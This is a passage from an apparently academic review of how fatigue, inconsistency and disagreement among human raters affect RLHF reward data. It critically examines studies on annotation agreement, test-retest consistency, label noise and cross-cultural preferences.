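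Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected if people picked among the five labels at random. This means a pair of students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The average run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, clearly for two students and less consistently for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling mechanically.

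The run lengths are weak evidence for this. In the final dataset, 43% of the tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Labels with these shares in random order would form runs averaging about 1.6 labels, so even the late runs are only slightly longer than expected by chance. If a student shifted to 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average in random order would rise to about 1.85, although such a shift could itself be a symptom of fatigue.

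Labeling speed was no better as a warning sign. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within one minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. This does not show that working at the same time improves judgment, because the delays grew in the later batches, which coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester. The effects of delay, fatigue and outside pressure are therefore hard to separate. Three people can label hundreds of tweets within a minute of each other only by working through the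 list at the same time and pace. The students were supposed to label independently, but near-perfect agreement on ambiguous material could mean that they sometimes conferred.

A fall in agreement also doesn't reveal whose judgment got worse. Repeating items, or placing items with known answers at random points in the job, would show this.

Fatigue may also limit how well raters can learn instructions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to judge clips of a delivery game by a fixed rule. Some learned to add up the points earned, and others learned to judge by regret, or how far the play fell short of the best possible play. The rules can conflict, because a vehicle that stops for a coin may finish a short clip with more points than one that drives straight towards a much larger prize.

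Each condition had 10 people, who each judged 50 pairs. When people learned a rule and judged clips in the same game, both rules brought their choices closer to the intended model. When they learned the rule in one game and applied it in another, the points rule still worked but the regret rule had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning about regret and then about a second game overloaded and tired people. The people who learned the regret rule did report worse focus and more difficulty following it. But the researchers did not test this explanation by varying the load, for example by adding a break. The regret rule may instead be harder to apply in an unfamiliar game because the rater has to work out the best route first.

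### Ratings, groups and demonstrations

Three small studies compared formats of feedback. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had people rate single clips of simulated robots as good or bad and compare pairs of clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface in which people choose two groups of clips and judge which group is better. The software turns each judgment into several pairwise preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested comparisons against demonstrations in which people moved a robot arm by hand.

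| Study | Formats | People | Effort | What the feedback yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues | Ratings and comparisons | 20, each using both | Comparisons felt more demanding | 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute; agents learned as well or better from ratings |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Groups and pairs | 10 experts, each using both | Groups were harder to use | 86.7% more preferences from groups in the same time; 10.8% errors against 12.8% |
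| Merker and colleagues | Comparisons and demonstrations | 12 for each format | Overall workload 17.4 against 24.2 (p = 0.205) | Not compared |

The first result conflicts with Casper and colleagues' view that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing. The number of levels may explain the difference, since a choice between good and bad is about the easiest rating possible. When one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two to eight levels, agents learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight. Comparisons also require people to watch two clips instead of one. Comparing took especially long when the clips were similar, as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

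Faster answers do not always provide more information. An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, so the ratings supplied at most 14 bits a minute and the comparisons at most 8.7. But if 90% of the clips are bad, as can happen early in training, even a perfectly accurate rating carries only 0.47 bits on average, or 6.6 bits a minute, while a comparison can still distinguish a bad clip from a worse one.

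The extra preferences from groups also add less information than the same number of independent preferences would, because one mistaken judgment about two groups produces several wrong preferences at once. In simulations that gave every method the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the software led to worse policies than pairs did, but groups picked by the simulated rater did not. In the study with people, the group interface produced better policies on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

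Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding than demonstrations, scoring 3.8 against 31.7 on the physical demand question of the NASA-TLX (p = 0.002). That question accounts for about two thirds of the difference in overall workload. Without it, the workload scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.658). The study was too small to show that the mental effort was equal. Its overall workload result is compatible with comparisons saving as much as 18 points or adding as much as 4. The demonstration scores also came from an earlier study with different participants.

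Merker and colleagues reduced workload more simply, by telling people what to look at. The same 12 people answered comparisons with and without a sentence naming the feature that the robot was uncertain about, such as its distance from a laptop. The sentence lowered their workload (p = 0.002) and improved the reward that the robot learned (p < 0.001). The researchers had supplied the correct feature, which a deployed robot would have to identify itself. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the feature relative to everything else.

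Raters can also explain their choices. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the rater marks the moments in each clip that decided the comparison, and training makes the reward model more sensitive to what happened at those moments. Agents learned faster from marked comparisons than from unmarked ones. But the rater was a computer program, which can mark clips without effort, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain would justify the extra work for a person.

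### Fitting a rationality level to each format

The same person will make more mistakes with a harder feedback format. The Boltzmann model can represent this with a separate β for each format, where β measures how reliably a person finds the best option. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell people which reward to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. For example, if people pick the better of two options 88% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, β is about 2.

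Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the rater picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward, this mistake has a probability of 27% if β is 1 but 0.7% if β is 5, so an algorithm that assumes the higher value treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. Underestimating β mainly makes the algorithm's estimate less certain, and if the feedback contains no mistakes, the true reward still fits it as well as any other. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

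The best format also depends on β. In their simulations, demonstrations provided more information than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when people made many mistakes, even when β was the same for both formats. A demonstrator can make many different uninformative mistakes, whereas a comparison has only two possible answers, and the algorithm can choose which options to compare so that the answer is informative.

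Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which feedback format to request.

A single calibration may not stay accurate for long. In the drift-diffusion model, β corresponds to twice the rater's caution, so β falls if a rater becomes hastier during a shift. An estimate from the start of the shift would then be too high, and overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. The method also doesn't account for how much time and mental effort each format requires.

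### When richer feedback is worth the effort

Richer feedback takes more effort per item but may need fewer items. A format that doubles the time per item saves time overall only if it more than halves the number of items needed. Whether it does depends partly on how long it takes to read or watch the material.

In the drift-diffusion example with v = 1, a careful choice that is 88% accurate gives 0.47 bits, and a hasty one that is 73% accurate gives 0.16. If only decision time counts, the hasty choice is slightly more efficient, at 0.69 bits per unit of time against 0.62. But if reading the options takes one additional unit, the careful choice gives 0.27 bits per unit and the hasty one 0.13. Similarly, a rater who has spent ten minutes reading a text can mark a faulty passage in little extra time, while marking the fault in a two-second clip might multiply the total time several times.

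None of these studies tested that prediction on professional raters of long outputs. The robot clips that White and colleagues used lasted one or two seconds, and the students needed only seconds for each tweet. Of these sources, only MultiPref has judgments of language models' answers. Half of those judgments came from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, but Kaufmann and colleagues left out pairs with a text longer than 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. The studies therefore provide no reliable estimate of how quickly accuracy declines over a working day for a contractor who spends 50 minutes reviewing a piece of code, as in the work on CriticGPT.

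## How often the same rater contradicts themselves

Researchers can measure inconsistency directly by showing a rater the same item twice, far enough apart that the rater has probably forgotten the first answer. Few researchers do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported such a test.

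### Showing raters the same item twice

Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and to label them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters disagreed about, so the rate for ordinary material may well be higher. No worker stood out as careless, with individual rates ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%.

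*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a test closer to RLHF. People compared two chatbot answers to one of their own questions, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten people judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They stayed with an answer they had first called "much better" in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and with one they had called "slightly better" in 17 of 29 (58.6%). This fits the expectation that weaker preferences are less stable, but the difference is not statistically significant with so few comparisons (p is about 0.17). A move to "about the same" also counted as a change, so people may have reversed their preference in less than 32% of pairs.

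Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Someone who does so 20% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The hard kidney cases therefore produced about as much inconsistency as the chatbot comparisons.

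Ratings were steadier in a study of how similar two chatbot answers are. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people score similarity from 1 to 5 and showed each person three pairs a second time, with the order of the answers swapped. Across the 24 repeats, people gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point. But the repeats came in the same sitting, sometimes after only 12 other pairs, so people may have remembered their first score. Describing how similar two answers are may also be easier to do consistently than choosing a favourite.

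Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report the widest range in rater self-consistency. They gave ten people a reasoning test, then asked them twice whether GPT-4 had answered a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. High scorers on the test repeated 92% of their verdicts, and low scorers repeated 45%. They recommend that developers screen raters with a reasoning test.

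The 45% repeat rate is hard to accept, since people who tossed a coin would repeat about half their verdicts. The low scorers differed from the expert's verdict on 34% of questions. If their errors in the two rounds had been independent, they should have repeated at least 55% of their verdicts. Alsagheer and colleagues give neither the size of the two groups nor the time between rounds, so their study is weak evidence for screening.

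| Study | Judgment | Interval | People | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which chatbot answer is better | Three days | 10 | 68% same choice |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for short texts | Two weeks | 16 | 74% same label |
| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient gets a kidney | Up to two weeks | 404 | 80–94% of answers matched the person's usual choice |
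| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two answers, 1 to 5 | Same sitting | 8 | 67–79% same score |
| Alsagheer and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | Not reported | 10 | 92% (high scorers), 45% (low scorers) |

### What a repeat rate reveals

Very different raters can have the same repeat rate of 68%. One might have a preference in every pair and choose the preferred option 80% of the time. Another might have a settled view on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, which also gives 36% + 64%/2 = 68%. Collecting more votes would reveal the first rater's preferences, but the second rater has no preference on most pairs. Showing each pair a third time would not distinguish them, since both would give three identical answers 52% of the time. With a fourth showing, they would give four identical answers 41% and 44% of the time, respectively, so a researcher would need many repeats to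 tell them apart.

Inconsistency also limits how well a reward model can predict choices. If raters have a preference in every pair, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies they choose against it about 15% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then predict only about 85% of their choices. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, and the raters' inconsistency probably caused part of its apparent error.

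Raters don't always change their answers by mistake. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable on cases that were difficult by their own standards, and when they took longer to decide, as the drift-diffusion model predicts for weak evidence. But people with fairly stable answers also came to rely on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on. They may have tired of weighing everything, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell from the choices alone which it was.

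Models fitted to one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and shifting decision rules than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, errors for the less stable people also increased with the time since training.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examined learning more directly by having people label techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling job. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on a chance-corrected scale, with experts at 0.51 and non-experts at 0.39. Some disagreement would be expected if the work had taught them anything.

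### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers express no preference. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many people seemed to have no stable opinion. Survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers can change greatly.

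A second line of research concerns preferences that people form while answering. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. People also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of the equivalent "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference still contains some information, because it reflects something the person cares about, but different wording might have brought out something else.

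To look for these patterns, Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers in their own conversations on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two prompts as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

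| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages are surprisingly far apart. Ghafouri and colleagues take the higher one, a median of 56.4%, to mean that a typical rater contradicted themselves on more than half of their similar pairs. However, it appears to come from a much larger set of pairs than the lower one. A robustness check in the paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent, which is close to the median. For PluriHarms, the same check uses the original 673 pairs, and the pooled rate and the median nearly match.

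The larger set probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, because the researchers matched prompts and PRISM participants often scored several answers to one prompt. A rater who gives a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 has not contradicted themselves. In the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and answer. The paper doesn't report how many pairs with the same prompt and answer received similar scores, so neither PRISM percentage is a test–retest rate.

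In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs into four categories.

| Category | Explanation | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot, and different considerations come to mind each time | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
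| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | An answer that merely repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view that has not yet settled | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a user's condemnation of insurrection leaders scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages apply only to these pairs, which the researchers selected for being inconsistent, and not to PRISM as a whole. The sorting also relied on a judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This made it almost certain that all 18 pairs with greetings, thanks and similar content would be classed as non-attitudes, which the paper reports as a finding.

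The "Hello" scores may instead reflect how each reply compared with the others the rater saw. A rater might give the best of several replies 100 and the worst 10, so the same reply could get 100 when the others were worse and 10 when they were better. The dog trainers' feedback on a step similarly depended on what they had seen before.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. Abercrombie and colleagues had earlier asked two experienced researchers to mark each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two agreed poorly (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their final labels did not explain which texts produced inconsistent answers.

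The evidence on wording comes from seven pairs of PluriHarms requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both requests in such a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. But raters as a group scored the first wording 15 points higher, perhaps because it mentioned "ignoring alarms", so they may have seen a difference between requests that the researchers treated as equivalent. In each of the other four pairs, one request was supposed to be more harmful, but 7.9% of the responses scored it more than 15 points below the other. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which request was worse, and seven pairs are too few to show how wording affects judgments on other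 topics.

### Random and one-sided errors

The effect of inconsistency on training depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and each vote flips at random with probability ε. The share of votes for A becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as the share of votes that flip, ε, is below one half, the observed preference p′ stays on the same side of 50% as the underlying preference p. If 20% of votes flip, an 80% preference for response A becomes 68%. The fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still has the higher reward.

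Now suppose that only votes for A flip. This could happen if B's confident tone helps hide a mistake, so that some raters who would have chosen A pick B instead. If a fraction δ of the votes for A switches, A's share of all votes falls from p to p′ = (1 − δ)p, which can be below one half.

| Raters who prefer A | Votes for A after 20% of all votes flip | Votes for A after 20% of A's votes switch to B |
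|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% | 48% |

In the last case, the reward model learns that B is better, and adding more raters only makes the wrong estimate of 48% for A more precise. More than 37.5% of A's votes must switch to B to reverse an 80% preference for A, but 17% is enough to reverse a 60% preference.

Developers can turn some one-sided errors into random ones by shuffling the order of the answers. Suppose raters who prefer the second answer wrongly vote for the first 40% of the time, while raters who prefer the first never switch. If the order is random, the preferred answer comes second half the time, so votes for either answer flip 20% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves an equivalence of this kind between one-sided and random errors and states when it holds. Shuffling doesn't help when something in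 the answer itself sways raters, such as a confident tone, because the tone stays with the answer in either position.

Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped a share of the choices in a public dataset before training. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the gaps between scores clearly shrank. One model stayed above 61% accuracy with 30% swapped, and accuracy reached the chance level of 50% only when half the choices were wrong. A developer who monitors accuracy alone could therefore miss substantial noise. The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose with the noise, from 0.16 to 0.39, so random errors in the labels led to partly systematic errors in the reward.

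*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had earlier found a similar tolerance for flipped labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making a quarter of the labels random lowered average accuracy on a benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%. A systematic shift in how raters used the scale did less damage, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. Systematic errors can therefore do less harm than random ones, though they do the most harm when they favour some answers over others.

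### Do inconsistent raters err in one direction?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is one-sided. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme. The ratio is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme, divided by the variance expected from the same number of scores drawn at random from all the rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across all requests.

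Raters with below-median ratios scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on the 100-point scale than the other raters did, and raters' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores. When the researchers removed the high-ratio raters, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a request was harmful flipped. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that pooling all raters makes the verdicts depend too much on unstable and permissive judgments.

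The ratio does not involve any repeated items, however. A rater who gives 90 to every request about self-harm has a low ratio. A rater who gives 90 to a request for instructions and 20 to a question about how to stay safe has a higher ratio and a lower average, without having contradicted themselves. The 13.2-point difference may therefore partly reflect a distinction between raters who condemn a whole topic and raters who distinguish between requests. There is also no independent standard to show that the stricter raters were right.

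In simulations with panels of five raters, drawing only from the low-ratio half instead of from everyone changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11. These counts need similar caution, because drawing from a random half of the raters would also change some borderline verdicts, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

A rater who is too permissive and scores every request 13 points too low would still rank the requests correctly. The bias would affect comparisons only if it were larger for some requests than for others. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

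### Inattention, noise models and averaging

A simpler explanation is that raters aren't paying attention, in which case clearer tasks and better quality control should fix most of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. The kidney study supports them, since all 404 people had passed its attention checks and still changed their answers, mostly on hard cases. The PRISM examples are weaker support because 18 of the 44 pairs were greetings and thanks, where a bored or tired rater might well stop paying attention.

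Screening out inconsistent raters by their personal characteristics looks unpromising for judgments of harm. Among 97 PluriHarms raters, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. This doesn't rule out the reasoning test that Alsagheer and colleagues propose, because their questions had right answers.

Others would handle inconsistency with a more detailed model of error, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flipped choice depend on the content of the two answers. Errors that vary with content shrink some reward gaps more than others, which distorts the trade-offs between them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the patterns they found, but argue that the four categories need different treatment. A developer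 should drop non-attitudes, repair the questions that cause artifacts and keep genuine preferences.

A noise model can help with random errors, because choices that are no better than a coin toss lose their influence on the fit. It has more trouble with one-sided errors. If raters' mistakes turn a 60% preference for A into 48%, the votes look the same as those of a group in which 48% really prefer A. To detect the mistakes, a developer needs information from outside the votes, such as items with known answers or a reworded version of the question.

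Random errors average out over many judgments, and the experiments with swapped labels suggest that it takes a lot of them to ruin a reward model. Some developers may therefore argue that current systems work well enough, but errors that favour one kind of answer do not average out. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common such errors are in RLHF data, or how much they change the trained systems.

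Developers could learn more by repeating some items during ordinary rating work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. That gives 100 repeats per rater, enough to estimate a repeat rate of 74% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 20 repeats, which the researchers consider sufficient, the standard error is about 10 points. Twenty repeats would identify most raters who choose at random, but would be too few to rank the crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, whose repeat rates were all between 67.5% and 81.5%.

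Asking a rater to judge the same answers again also cannot reveal that they understand the instructions differently from everyone else. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" can agree with themselves every time, and the difference appears only when other people judge the same answers.

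## How often raters disagree with one another, and why

The simplest measure of how far raters agree is raw agreement, the share of items on which two of them give the same label. But two people who label at random will also match some of the time, and more often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

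Suppose two raters choose between two labels and agree on 75% of items. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of items by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. If both give the first label to 80% of items, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa falls to (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall label frequencies. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports raw agreement and alpha for three people who classified texts from 14 political science studies. When they marked whether texts were about commercial issues, they agreed 90% of the time, but alpha was 0.37. For texts about gun control, they agreed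 72% of the time and alpha was 0.41. Few texts concerned commercial issues, so answering "no" every time would also have produced high raw agreement. With so few positive labels among 100 texts, changing one label can shift alpha considerably.

### Agreement on chatbot answers

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites agreement rates for early RLHF data of 63% for Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers and 73–77% for OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. Anthropic's figure is the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers. At OpenAI, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. All three rates involve researchers, so none measures how often two ordinary raters agree.

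With later datasets, researchers can compare raters with one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Kaufmann and colleagues later used MultiPref's response times. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Broukhim and colleagues collected new judgments of answers from PRISM, and about nine people read and scored each answer.

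| Data | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless answers (2022) | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% raw |
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Raters with researchers; researchers with one another | 77%; 73% raw |
| MultiPref (2024) | Raters with raters | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Raters with raters | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| PRISM answers, judged again (2026) | Raters with raters | Alpha 0.22 for choices |
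| 14 political science studies (2026) | Three researchers with one another | Alpha −0.02 to 0.87 |

The weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so two raters who strongly prefer opposite answers lower it much more than two who prefer the same answer, one strongly and one slightly. If the answers appear in random order and raters cannot declare a tie, chance agreement is 50%. The early agreement rates then correspond to a kappa of about 0.26 for Anthropic and 0.46 to 0.54 for OpenAI. The statistics and tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but agreement in the newer data is far from perfect.

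Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict an individual's choices. Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree on 63% of comparisons. If every pair of answers splits people in the same proportion, the majority's share m satisfies m² + (1 − m)² = 0.63, so the best possible model would predict about 75% of choices. If raters are instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 63% of the time, but the best possible model would predict only 63% of choices.

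Averaging over more raters makes the score more reliable but does not make the raters agree more. Among the people who read the PRISM answers, differences between the answers accounted for only 24% of the variation in individual scores. The rest came from each rater's generosity, their tastes and noise. The reliability of an average over k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rater. With r = 0.24, it is 0.49 for three raters and 0.74 for nine. Another panel of nine would produce similar averages, but both panels could contain a similar dissatisfied minority.

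### What contested pairs have in common

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of answers where raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, then tested it on 50 more from each.

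| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | The answers follow different valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
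| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | The answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. The shares also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts came from a collection designed to test harmlessness, which helps explain why refusals are a more common cause of disagreement there.

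Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes cause most disagreements and that errors cause a minority. The table is only suggestive evidence for this, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and agreed only moderately when they sorted the same pairs (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Showing that length divides raters would also require knowing how often answers differ in length when raters agree.

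The study's results on reward models don't depend on this sorting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred. The average was 80% on contested pairs and 82% on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choices lowered the first two figures to 67% and 66%, so the model became less confident but was still about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

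They also tested whether small gaps between scores could identify contested pairs, measuring how often a contested pair ranked as more contested than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The Bradley–Terry models trained on majority choices reached 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread of rewards for each answer reached 62% and 58%, so it did better than guessing but would still misplace many pairs.

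Raters who choose different answers may still find both acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent, which can reasonably be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer.

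A majority of participants accepted more than one answer on 79% of prompts, which shows that choosing a single winner leaves out answers people would accept. It is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65% of answers overall, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, more than one would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers, and is not evidence that they agreed on which ones to accept.

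### Country, values and personal taste

If disagreement reflects real differences between people, those differences may follow nationality, values or individual taste. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then each held up to seven conversations. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of the study's 21 language models answered the participant's prompt, and the participant scored every answer.

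The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Mistral-7B rose seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Africa, and LLaMA-7B fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. But random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be noise. Participants also chose their own topics, and a model may do well on one subject and badly on another. People in the United States, for example, asked about abortion more often than people elsewhere.

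To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who had asked nearly the same thing. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within such groups. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared, usually alongside three others. A developer who picked one model for everyone would therefore have picked one that most participants did not rank first.

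Community Alignment, a project at Meta, gave people in different countries the same prompts and answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel advice, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of answers ranged either from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, or from economic and physical security to self-expression. These two dimensions explain many differences between countries in the World Values Survey.

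The distributions of preferences on the two dimensions looked similar across the five countries, though people's scores varied widely within each country. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that nationality mattered little because the requests were not political. The World Values Survey finds large national differences on religion and abortion, so their result should not be extended to questions about those topics.

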